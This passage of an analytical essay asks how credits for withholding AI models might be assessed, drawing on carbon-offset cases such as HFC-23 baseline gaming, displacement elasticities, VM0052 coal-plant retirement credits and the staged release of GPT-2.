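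Each project's score is its emission reductions multiplied by an additionality factor between 0 and 1, then divided by the number of credits issued. A wind farm can deliver all the electricity promised and still score zero if its additionality factor is zero. The formula for a safety credit uses *q*, the probability that the developer would otherwise have released the model, in the same way.

| Project type | Share of credits backed by real reductions |
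| --- | --- |
| Wind power (China) | 0% |
| Improved forest management (United States) | 0% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |

The two zeros mean that the studies found no statistically significant effect, which is weaker than showing that no project had one. The wind figure comes entirely from China, because the Indian study identifies only the most obvious cases and doesn't estimate an overall share. The figures for the two industrial gases come from a handful of plants.

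### Refrigerant factories

HFC-23 has the best score in the table, although it was the subject of the CDM's best-known scandal. The problem was how much of the gas a factory would have produced without credits. Destroying the gas was additional in the usual sense, because a factory has no commercial reason to do so and would probably have released it without credits or regulation.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The CDM counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory could earn 11,700 credits by destroying one tonne. The amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22 depends on the plant and how the operator runs it. The table assumes a price of $10 a credit, about what credits had reached within a few years of the CDM's launch.

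| Waste gas as a share of refrigerant output | HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant | Credits | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 40 kg | 468 | $4,680 |
| 1% | 10 kg | 117 | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | 2 kg | 23 | $234 |

Destroying the gas was cheap. CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group, put the running cost at less than 10 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or under $47 for the quantity in the first row. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* repeats a 2006 New York Times report that a planned incinerator in Quzhou, China, would cost $5 million to build and earn about $500 million in credits.

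The method for crediting these projects, AM0001, included caps to stop factories from making extra waste gas. UNFCCC's *Accounting eligible HFC-23* sets out the formula the UN used, which based the limit on a plant's highest past output of refrigerant and its past waste rate. A plant could still earn credits for extra gas if its output or waste rate would otherwise have fallen. Suppose a plant once made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year with a waste rate of 3 percent, so it can earn credits for up to 300 tonnes of gas. Demand has since fallen to 7,000 tonnes, and better operation could reduce the waste rate to 2 percent. Without credits, the plant would produce 140 tonnes of gas. With them, its owner has a reason to produce the full 300 tonnes and collect 3.5 million credits, of which only 1.6 million would represent gas that the plant would otherwise have released.

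The monitoring data showed much the same pattern. CDM Watch (2010) told the UN that annual refrigerant production very often just matched or exceeded the creditable amount. Some plants cut or stopped production when they reached that amount, and started again when the next crediting year began. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found from registered projects' data that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Probst and colleagues could calculate a baseline for only two of the 19 projects Schneider had studied, numbers 151 and 1105, because these had periods without credits. Both produced less waste gas in those periods.

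Schneider and Kollmuss found larger effects in Russia, under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's other crediting mechanism. Three projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised waste gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region as one of the sites. The amount of SF6 waste gas was up to 85 times the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's default values.

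Probst and colleagues calculated the scores for these gases in the earlier table by dividing the waste gas a plant would probably have produced without credits by the amount it produced with them. The score of 68 percent for HFC-23 therefore means that plants produced about 46 percent more gas than they would have without credits, and the 16 percent for SF6 means they produced about six times as much. The plants destroyed the gas they received credits for, but buyers used the credits for the extra gas to justify emissions elsewhere.

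Two other effects could change the total, in opposite directions. Under the caps, plants earned nothing for destroying gas above the limit, so some real reductions may have gone uncredited. Credited plants may also have taken business from uncredited plants that produced less waste gas per tonne, as CDM Watch argued in 2010. In that case, some of the gas in the credited plants' baselines would not have existed without the programme.

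### Changes to the baseline

The CDM's Executive Board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010, after its technical panel confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001* describes how the panel then examined a lower creditable waste rate of 1 percent, or slightly more for factories that also burned the gas from their uncredited production lines. CDM Watch objected that at 1 percent the credits could still be worth more than the cost of making the refrigerant, and asked for 0.2 percent.

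The revised method did not apply to crediting periods already under way. One project in Ulsan, South Korea, could still receive up to 4.3 million credits under the old rules, according to PR Newswire's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*, a press release critical of the decision. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. Most plants never used the new method, because they stopped seeking credits when demand disappeared. The loss of buyers probably did more to end the incentive than the lower baseline.

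Schneider had proposed an ambitious emission benchmark for the baseline. A benchmark that doesn't depend on the plant's own record gives the owner no reason to produce more waste gas per tonne of refrigerant. If the benchmark is low enough, the owner also has little reason to make extra refrigerant to earn credits.

The Article 6.4 mechanism, the Paris Agreement's successor to the CDM, sets baselines below business as usual. An assessor might do this by taking 10 percent off whatever the applicant presents as business as usual. A factory that would have emitted 100 tonnes but raised its waste gas to 150 would then get a baseline of 135, which is still 35 tonnes too high. A wind farm that would have been built without support would still get 90 percent of its credits. A lower baseline makes up for modest overestimates, but an assessor still has to test additionality and find a baseline that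 the applicant can't influence.

VoxDev, a website on development economics, says the rules for trading under Article 6 are similar to the CDM's and warns that the same problems could return. According to Calel and colleagues, the 2021 Glasgow climate agreement is also set to admit an estimated 3 billion tonnes' worth of old CDM credits into the new system.

### Credit for a withheld model

Under the same tests, an AI developer seeking credit for withholding a model would have to show that it would otherwise have released it. The developer would therefore gain from exaggerating the model's expected profits, whereas a wind developer, which had to show that it would not have built its farm without credits, gained from understating them. An internal sales forecast would be weak evidence if the company wrote it knowing that it might claim a credit later.

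The common practice test would cause a further difficulty. If competitors usually release models of this kind, the developer could argue that its own release was more plausible, which raises *q*. But those competing models also lower *H*, the harm that its release would have added.

The refrigerant case is a closer parallel, because an AI developer could earn more by building a more dangerous model and withholding it, just as a factory could earn more by producing more waste gas and destroying it. Suppose a company trains a hazardous model only to collect the credit. It tells the assessor that it would have released the model with a probability of 0.9, that the release would have caused 10 units of expected harm, and that the displacement rate is 0.2. The formula gives a credit of 0.9 × 10 × 0.8, or 7.2 units. The true probability of release, *q*, is zero, so the company deserves no credit.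 If the risks of theft and internal use add 1 unit of expected harm, the company is credited with removing 7.2 units when it has added 1.

Refrigerant factories had to produce the gas before they could earn credits for destroying it, and an assessor could measure the amount. An AI company might be able to claim credit without building a model, by announcing plans for a dangerous one and then cancelling them. An assessor could ask whether the company had reserved enough chips and assigned staff, but a company preparing an ordinary large model would have done the same. Credits for not training a model would therefore be easier to fake than credits for withholding a trained one.

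One safeguard would be an external benchmark like the one Schneider proposed. For example, an assessor could cap *H* at the harm expected from the most dangerous model already on the market. Building a more dangerous model would then earn no extra credit. But a company that withheld the first model with a new and dangerous capability would get no more credit than one that withheld a copy of that existing model, even though its restraint could prevent far more harm.

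## Coal, oil and farmland left unused: measuring displacement

A refrigerant factory that burned its waste gas could keep selling refrigerant, so its customers had no reason to go elsewhere. An owner who leaves oil in the ground, closes a coal plant early or stops farming a field takes the product off the market. Withholding an AI model is most like these cases, because the buyers remain and can turn to other suppliers.

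### The elasticity formula

If a company stops mining a small share of the world's coal, the price rises, and other producers mine more and buyers use less until supply and demand match again. The supply elasticity of the other producers, e_s, is the percentage by which their output grows when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage change in consumption for the same price rise, and it is normally negative.

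Let the company withdraw *w* percent of the market and let the price rise by *p* percent. The extra output and the lower consumption together have to cover the gap:

w = (e_s × p) + (|e_d| × p)

The part that others replace is e_s × p. Dividing it by *w* gives the displacement rate:

d = e_s / (e_s + |e_d|)

With a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of −0.4, withdrawing 1 percent of the coal on the market raises the price by 1 percent. Other producers then supply 0.6 percent more and buyers use 0.4 percent less, so 60 percent of the withdrawn coal is replaced.

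| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Share replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 60% |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 75% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 43% |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 43% |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100% |

Only the ratio of the two matters, so doubling both leaves the rate at 60 percent. If buyers can't cut back at all, other producers replace all the withheld supply.

The formula measures displacement in tonnes of coal rather than in harm. If the displacement rate by tonnage is 60 percent and the replacement coal emits 20 percent more per tonne, the displacement rate for emissions is 0.6 × 1.2, or 72 percent. If the replacement emits twice as much per tonne, the rate is 120 percent and the withdrawal has increased emissions.

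### Timber

Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derived a fuller version for forests that owners stop logging. It includes the size of the withdrawal and the relative carbon density of the forest left standing and the forest logged instead. With a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of −0.4, other producers replace 60 percent of the lost timber when a very small owner stops logging, but only 43 percent when the owner supplied half the market, because fewer producers are left to expand. A small project therefore loses a larger share of its benefit to displacement, even though it displaces little in total.

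It is easy to put the wrong elasticity into the formula. Murray and colleagues consider a country with about 1 percent of the world timber market, where the world elasticities of supply and demand are both 1 in size. If the country raised its own price slightly, nearly all its customers would switch to foreign suppliers, so the demand elasticity it faces is about −200. Using −200 gives a displacement rate of 0.5 percent, which is roughly right for logging inside the country but leaves out the extra logging abroad. Using the world elasticities gives a rate of 50 percent.

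Displacement is lower if buyers don't accept timber from other forests as a substitute. If only half of the lost demand moves to other forests, a displacement rate of 60 percent falls to 30 percent for a small withdrawal. But a product's rarity doesn't guarantee lower displacement. Mahogany has few close substitutes, so buyers who can't get it from one site in Bolivia may pay more and look for it elsewhere in Bolivia or in Brazil, which raises displacement.

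Murray and colleagues compared the formula with a real case. In the 1990s, the US government restricted logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, mainly to protect endangered species. Federal harvests in the West fell by an average of 2.1 billion board feet a year between 1990 and 1995. Wear and Murray had earlier used a model of the lumber market to estimate how much other forests supplied in response.

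| Area included | Share of the lost timber replaced |
| --- | --- |
| Western United States | 43% |
| Whole continental United States | 58% |
| United States and Canada | 84% |

The estimate almost doubles as the boundary widens, which is a reason to be wary of checks that look only at land near a project. The formula predicted 87 percent, close to the 84 percent estimated for North America. This match supports the formula less than it appears to, because the elasticities used in the prediction came from the same market model that produced the estimate.

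For other types of project, Murray and colleagues used a simulation of US forestry and farming that tracked carbon instead of timber. Displacement ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. It was 16 percent for setting aside old forest in the Pacific Northwest, compared with 68 percent for forest in the south-central states. Part of the reason is that loggers kept out of northwestern old growth moved to younger southern forests, which store less carbon. Protecting southern forest sent some loggers to the Northwest. Displacement was only 7 to 17 percent under a national scheme that paid for new forest and charged for clearing, since landowners who cleared other land in response had to pay for it.

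### Farmland

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land. It has retired more than 30 million acres since the mid-1980s, at a cost of about $2 billion a year. Retiring land reduces the supply of crops, which can raise prices and make other land worth ploughing. In 2000 the economist JunJie Wu estimated that for every 100 acres retired in the central United States, farmers began cultivating about 20 acres that had not been cropland. The new fields offset 9 percent of the reduction in water erosion and 14 percent of the reduction in wind erosion. Both shares are below 20 percent, which suggests that the new fields eroded less per acre than the retired ones.

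Roberts and Bucholtz challenged the estimate in an exchange over the following years. Farmers tend to enrol poor land, which moves in and out of cultivation anyway because small price changes affect whether it is worth farming. A county with a lot of poor land will therefore have many retired acres and many newly ploughed ones, even if the programme caused none of the ploughing. When Roberts and Bucholtz used changes over time instead of differences between places, they found little or no displacement.

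Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that this account of enrolment didn't fit the programme's rules or its data. Wu added that statistical tests had not rejected the original estimate's assumption that enrolment was unrelated to the other causes of ploughing. But a test can fail to reject a false assumption when the data are too noisy, so these tests don't settle the dispute.

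Later work tends to find some displacement. Fleming (2010) used satellite images of 1,053 counties and found displacement, but less than Wu had estimated. *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program* studied individual farms and found that the average farmer who enrolled part of a farm converted 25 percent of the farm's uncultivated land to crops. That figure isn't comparable with Wu's, because it is a share of the uncultivated land rather than of the land retired. A farmer who retires 100 acres and ploughs a quarter of a 40-acre pasture has replaced only 10 percent of the retired land.

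Hellerstein's *USDA Land Retirement Programs* cites an estimate that about 8 percent of the enrolled acres would have left production without the programme. The other 92 percent are additional, so *q* in the formula for a safety credit is 0.92. Paying for 100 acres then takes about 74 out of cultivation at Wu's displacement rate of 0.2, or 92 if there is no displacement, as Roberts and Bucholtz's results would allow.

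### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields. In return he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion, roughly half what the government expected to earn from the oil. Donors would receive certificates that Ecuador promised to repay if it ever drilled.

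By August 2013 the trust fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the sum. Correa cancelled the offer, and production began in 2016. That the government drilled when the money didn't come is fairly good evidence that the restraint would have been additional. It also shows why a donor might have hesitated, since a later government could have taken the money and drilled anyway, and the certificates would have protected donors only if that government was willing to repay them.

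In a referendum in August 2023, about 59 percent of voters in Ecuador chose to keep the remaining oil in the ground, with no payment attached. The Constitutional Court had allowed one year for the withdrawal, but the government began closing wells in August 2024 and said the work would last until 2029. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador in 2025 to carry out the voters' decision, but the field was still producing oil two years after the vote. If Ecuador now offered credits for leaving the same oil in the ground, they would fail the usual test of additionality, because the law already requires production to stop.

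Ecuador put the avoided emissions at 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the amount that burning all the oil would release. That figure did not account for other producers pumping more oil in response. At the illustrative displacement rate of 60 percent, and if the replacement oil were equally polluting, the reduction would be 163 million tonnes. But oil pumped in another country would not harm Yasuní's forest or the Indigenous groups who live there in isolation, although it might do harm where it is pumped. The same decision can therefore have a high displacement rate for one kind of harm and a low one for another.

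### Credits for closing coal plants early

Verra's method for coal plants, VM0052, came out in May 2025. It was the first of its kind, and the Coal to Clean Credit Initiative (CCCI), led by the Rockefeller Foundation, developed it with Verra's help. An owner earns credits for the emissions a plant would have produced between its actual closure and its *baseline retirement date*, when it would have closed anyway. Under Verra's *Combined Baseline and Additionality Assessment for Accelerated Retirement of Coal-Fired Power Plants* (2026), a draft revision of the rules, this is the earliest of five dates:

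- the date by which a law or government plan requires closure
- the end of the plant's technical life
- the end of its long-term contract to sell electricity
- a closure date already agreed in another financing deal
- the first year in which early closure would make financial sense without credits

The last of these is the first year in which, by the owner's calculation, closing the plant and supplying its electricity some other way would require no more revenue than keeping it running. The original rules moved this date one year earlier to allow for uncertainty. The draft of March 2026 instead moves it earlier by a tenth of a year for each year of early closure, which is a smaller deduction for any closure brought forward by less than ten years. If a plant closes in 2030 and the calculation gives 2038, the original rules set the date at 2037, while the draft deducts only 0.8 years and sets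 it slightly later.

Critics had asked for more caution. In *Assessment of VCS methodology VM0052 on Accelerated Retirement of Coal-Fired Power Plants*, Fallasch, Schneider and Hermann (2025) considered the financial test generally appropriate, but noted that it depends on forecasts such as the future cost of electricity. They thought that even the one-year deduction might be too small, and wanted owners to show how the date changes under different assumptions. Carbon Market Watch, which paid for that assessment, made a similar criticism of the method's static assumptions in *Walking on hot coal* (2025). But CCCI (2025), which also has an interest because it developed the method, argued that the method gives earlier baseline dates, and so fewer credits, than detailed models of the electricity system.

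A plant might also have run less often as solar power grew. Under the rules, its assumed output is therefore the lowest of its own averages over recent years and the average use of at least two similar plants that stay open. These plants act as a small control group, which the older forest methods lacked. Fallasch and colleagues recommended including every plant that meets the criteria, so that an owner can't pick the two busiest.

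### Checking the replacement power

Closing a coal plant does not reduce demand for electricity much, and VM0052 assumes that other plants replace all of the lost output. In the elasticity formula, this is the case where demand doesn't respond and 100 percent is replaced. Emissions fall only if the replacement power is cleaner, so the method includes a check on where that power comes from.

The owner submits a plan that pairs the closure with named renewable plants. Any of the coal plant's electricity that they don't replace is counted as coming from the grid, and the owner must deduct the emissions from generating it. Verra's *Accelerated Retirement of Coal-Fired Power Plants Using a Just Transition* (2026) estimates these emissions by weighting existing plants that could run more at 40 percent and recently built plants at 60 percent. If the first group emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour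 (MWh) and the second emits 0.4, the grid figure is 0.6. The table applies this to an invented coal plant that produced 1 million MWh a year and emitted 1 million tonnes.

| Electricity from paired renewables | Grid emissions | Displacement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 540,000 t | 54% |
| 25% | 450,000 t | 45% |
| 50% | 300,000 t | 30% |
| 100% | 0 t | 0% |

The original rules required paired renewables to cover 10 percent of the coal plant's capacity at the start and 40 percent by the end of the first crediting period. Capacity overstates how much of the plant's electricity solar panels can replace. On the Philippine island of Luzon in 2024, coal plants ran for the equivalent of 6,076 hours at full power and solar plants for 1,369. At those rates, solar panels with 40 percent of a coal plant's capacity would supply about 9 percent of its electricity. The March 2026 draft raised the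 thresholds to 25 and 50 percent and added a third, 100 percent by the end of the second crediting period, but still measured them by capacity.

The renewable plants must also be additional. An owner can count a renewable plant if its contract or regulatory approval depends on the coal plant closing, or if it opens earlier than the grid operator had planned. Fallasch and colleagues would drop the second option, because a fall in the price of solar panels could also bring the opening forward. Gold Standard's *Joined-Up Sustainable Transition (JUST)* (2026), a competing method, ties each closure to the construction of a specific renewable plant.

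VM0052 is also designed to stop owners from building coal plants in order to be paid for closing them. A plant qualifies only if its construction began before the end of 2021. Credits stop if a private owner applies to build another coal plant anywhere in the world, but this restriction doesn't bind other companies.

### The South Luzon plant

The first pilot is the South Luzon plant in the Philippines, which opened in 2015. Its operator gives its capacity as 246 megawatts in ACEN's *Verra launches world's first transition credits methodology* (2025), while Fallasch and colleagues give 270. When the plant changed hands in 2022, the new owners agreed to close it by 2040, about 25 years before the end of its technical life. Credits would bring the closure forward again, to 2030.

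The earlier deal greatly shortens the baseline. The project expects to avoid up to 1.9 million tonnes a year, or about 19 million over ten years. If the baseline ran to the end of the plant's technical life, the owners could claim more than 66 million tonnes over 35 years. The rule about existing financing deals prevents this, as does the plant's sales contract, which also ends in 2040.

ACEN plans to replace the plant with 1.4 gigawatts of solar panels and batteries. At average operating hours for Luzon, the panels would produce about 1.9 million MWh a year, compared with 1.6 million from a 270-megawatt coal plant. On these figures, the displacement rate could be close to zero. But Semirara, a mining and power company, is considering a 700-megawatt coal plant in the same city. The country's ban on new coal plants exempts those already planned when it began in 2020. If the closure made Semirara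 more likely to build, the new plant could cancel the benefit. If Semirara would have built anyway, its plant is an independent arrival and belongs in the baseline.

As of May 2026, the plant was still a pilot. S&P Global's Chinese-language report *生态繁荣周* (2026) put the expected credit price at $35 to $50 a tonne, or roughly $65 million to $95 million a year in revenue. In April, Singapore, whose companies can use foreign credits to cover part of their carbon tax, signed an agreement with the Philippines that allows credit trading between the two countries. The International Energy Agency warned that demand was still too weak to support investment in early closures. The Philippine energy department has also backed a second pilot, at a plant owned by Aboitiz Power, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOE backs private sector's carbon credit plan for coal plant retirement* (2025).

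A revised version of the method took effect in late October 2026 and changed the pairing levels and the treatment of displacement, according to Verra's *VM0052 Accelerated Retirement of Coal-Fired Power Plants Using a Just Transition* (2026). Owners can still register under the original version until 30 November 2027. Crediting begins only when a plant closes, so South Luzon can't earn credits until it closes.

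### Buying the deposits others would use

VM0052 tracks the electricity supply but not the coal the plant stops buying. South Luzon buys its coal from Semirara's mine, and after the closure Semirara can sell that coal to someone else. When a buyer leaves a market, the price falls and other buyers use more. The displacement rate is |e_d| / (e_s + |e_d|), or 40 percent with the elasticities used above.

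The economist Bård Harstad proposed a way around both kinds of displacement in *Buy Coal!* (2012). Harstad imagines a coalition of countries that want to cut emissions while the rest of the world does not. If the coalition burns less coal, the price falls and others burn more. Cutting its mining instead raises the price, which leads others to mine more. Harstad's solution is for the coalition to first buy the foreign deposits that are barely worth mining, which a higher price would bring into use, and leave them in the ground. Foreign supply then no longer responds to small changes in price, so e_s and the displacement rate are both zero, and the coalition can cut its own mining without anyone replacing it. It doesn't need to tax its own consumers, so the coal price stays the same everywhere and the other kind of displacement doesn't arise.

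In an invented example, coal costs $50 a tonne. Each $1 rise leads foreign mines to produce 3 million tonnes more a year and buyers to use 2 million tonnes less. The coalition closes mines that produced 30 million tonnes a year. If it buys no foreign deposits, the price rises by $6 and foreign mines replace 18 million tonnes, or 60 percent. To prevent this, the coalition has to buy every foreign deposit that would become profitable between $50 and $65, not just those that would become profitable by $56, because without replacement coal the price must rise by $15 before buyers use 30 million tonnes less. Those deposits could together produce 45 million tonnes a year.

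These deposits earn nothing at $50, so they should be cheap, but an owner who foresees a price of $65 will ask for more, and the last owner to sell can ask for the most. The coalition also needs the host governments to respect the sale for decades, and Ecuador's reversal shows how quickly a government can change its policy. New discoveries or cheaper mining would create more deposits to buy.

### Where the formula fails for AI

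One tonne of coal can replace another, but AI models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Most customers of a withheld model might want help with office work and switch easily to a competitor, with little effect on risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may find no substitute if only the withheld model is good enough. The displacement rate could then be 90 percent for sales but close to zero for serious harm. The rate for harm could also be higher than the rate for sales, if the few users who switch go to a model with much weaker safeguards. An elasticity estimated from prices and sales would not measure the displacement of harm.

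Supply also responds to price differently in AI than in coal. A coal company that expands has to dig deeper or poorer seams, so its output rises gradually with the price. In AI, e_s for a capability is close to zero until a rival developer has an equivalent model. Once a rival has one, it can serve many more customers at a similar cost, as long as it has enough chips. If e_s is then 10 and the demand elasticity is −0.4, the rate is 96 percent. A single average rate would hide this jump, so an assessor needs to know how long it will take a rival to get an equivalent model.

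The formula also assumes that each producer is too small to influence the market and responds only to the price. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each may change its plans in response to another's. Murray and colleagues' correction for size would give a leading developer a lower displacement rate, but it leaves out these strategic reactions.

The largest difference between withholding a model and leaving coal in the ground may be the spread of knowledge. Leaving coal unmined doesn't help anyone else learn to mine, but a company that trains a model and withholds it has still developed new methods, which its staff can take to a competitor. Competitors also learn from its announcement that the capability is achievable. The formula describes how much more rivals produce when the price rises, whereas this knowledge lets them produce more at any price. A company that never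 trains the model doesn't spread this knowledge, so its displacement rate may be lower.

This also limits Harstad's solution. A deposit exists in one place, and whoever buys it can keep it out of use. A developer that sold its model to a cautious buyer would still have the staff and methods to train another. Chips are more like a deposit, since nobody can train a large model without them, but manufacturers can make more.

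## GPT-2, Claude and GPT-5: early claims of restraint, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Within about six months, students at two universities had built their own versions. GPT-2 is therefore a rare chance to see how much of a delay remains after other people respond. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude in 2022 tests how restraint affects rivals. OpenAI's 2023 statement that it was not training GPT-5 tests additionality, which is whether the restraint changed what the company would have done anyway.

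### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages. Getting a good passage usually took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions over the following months.

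| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Share of full size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The February announcement contained no staged release schedule. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved to a "staged release" in May. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". An assessor in February could not have known whether the credit should cover six months, nine months or an indefinite period. An assessor who read only the November post might have thought OpenAI had planned a nine-month delay from the start.

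OpenAI would probably have released GPT-2 if it had not been worried about misuse. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called the decision to withhold the model unusual, because AI researchers were normally very open about sharing trained models. Under a common practice test, this suggests a high value for *q*, the probability of release. Howard also described a largely negative reaction from academics in the field, some of whom thought OpenAI was only seeking publicity. Even if they were right, the public still didn't get the model, so the restraint could be additional on the broad definition. A publicity motive would be a better reason to doubt OpenAI's claims about the danger, and therefore *H*, the expected harm from release.

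### Copies of the full model

*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes Leahy's attempt, as an undergraduate in Munich, to build the full-size GPT-2. Google provided the computing power free through a research programme. Leahy, who had never worked with this type of model, spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. On 6 June, Leahy announced that the model would go online on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason to withhold it.

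A week later, Leahy decided not to publish. A long conversation with OpenAI staff did not change Leahy's mind, but a later one with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, did. The researcher argued that someone would eventually build something dangerous, and that by then researchers should be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. The decision prevented little direct harm, because the copy appears to have been weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released.

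In late August, within days of OpenAI's third release, two master's students at Brown University published a working copy of GPT-2. Neither had previous experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. They adapted the code for Grover, a model other researchers had built to study machine-written fake news, and collected their own web pages using links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Their copy scored about the same as GPT-2 on most of the test datasets.

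This copy was at least partly a reaction to the withholding. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they replicated the full model because OpenAI had not released it. They also wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't. If OpenAI had released GPT-2 in February, Gokaslan's group would have had little reason to rebuild it, so their copy counts as displacement.

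OpenAI withheld the full model for 264 days, and the copy was public for roughly the last 75 of them. If the copy was as useful as the original and the risk was spread evenly over the period, the displacement rate was 75 / 264, or about 28 percent. The true rate was probably lower. By late August, OpenAI had released a half-size version, so withholding the full model removed less risk per day than it had in the spring.

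Other models would probably have appeared whatever OpenAI did. By August, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Salesforce released one with 1.6 billion in September, and Google released T5, with up to 11 billion, in October. These companies were building bigger language models for their own reasons, so their models are independent arrivals, which reduce the harm that OpenAI's release could have added in the autumn.

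### Developers that followed OpenAI's example

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size version. It isn't clear how many had started because OpenAI withheld the model. But several developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, and Grover's developers adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

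If these groups would otherwise have published their largest models, OpenAI's restraint also reduced the risk from those models. That would lower the displacement rate, possibly below zero. At a rate of −0.2, the factor (1 − *d*) is 1.2, and the credit is a fifth larger than if no one had responded. But OpenAI had a reason to present the other groups as following its example, and some of them might have been cautious anyway.

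Such an informal norm is also easy to break. Leahy followed it, but the students at Brown did not. Suppose six groups have a copy of a model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which uses GPT-2 as a case study, considers how the existing scientific field provides an insecure footing for new ways of governing AI research.

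In its May update, OpenAI listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors it had considered when deciding what to release, and judged that many others could already train a system like the 355-million-parameter version. This is a reasonable way to decide when withholding has stopped being useful, but it means that how long OpenAI held back depended partly on how quickly others caught up.

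### Misuse and the use of the delay

When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and its evidence came mostly from a period when only the smaller versions were public. Still, if the half-size model caused no visible harm, the full one would probably have caused little in the same months. That suggests a low *H*, and so a small credit whatever the displacement rate.

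The research partners did find that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained GPT-2 on extremist texts and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI cited the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. That gap also means that withholding the full model from August to November made little difference to how convincing publicly available machine-written text could be.

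The warnings may have been right about later models. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compares the decision to a financial trade, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. A credit for withholding GPT-2 in 2019 can't include harm from more capable models in 2024, unless withholding it also delayed those models or helped people prepare for them.

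One of OpenAI's stated aims was to give the AI community time to discuss the implications. In Gan's model of safety research, a delay is useful only if people learn from it. Researchers did learn how persuasive the text was and how hard it was to detect, but they didn't find a reliable defence. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector might need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. By November, its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. Out of a million posts, a detector with 95 percent accuracy would misclassify 50,000, compared with 100 to 1,000 for one in OpenAI's estimated range.

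The partners could also have done this research after a public release, but withholding the model gave them a head start over people who might misuse it. Gokaslan and colleagues thought withholding did more to hold back defenders, because large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. In November OpenAI also gave detection as a reason for releasing the full model.

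OpenAI had a different reason for waiting until then. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but it had kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". The experience may have helped other developers plan their releases. OpenAI would have to claim credit for that separately from any harm it avoided by keeping GPT-2 scarce, because GPT-2 was no longer scarce by then.

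The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final release of GPT-2 under a headline that made light of the original concern. An overstated claim of danger can make the next warning less credible, and the credit formula has no term for this effect.

### Claude and the start of the chatbot race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, the company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. TIME's 2024 profile of the company says that training ended that summer, and that Anthropic wanted to do more safety testing and was worried about setting off a race to build more powerful systems.

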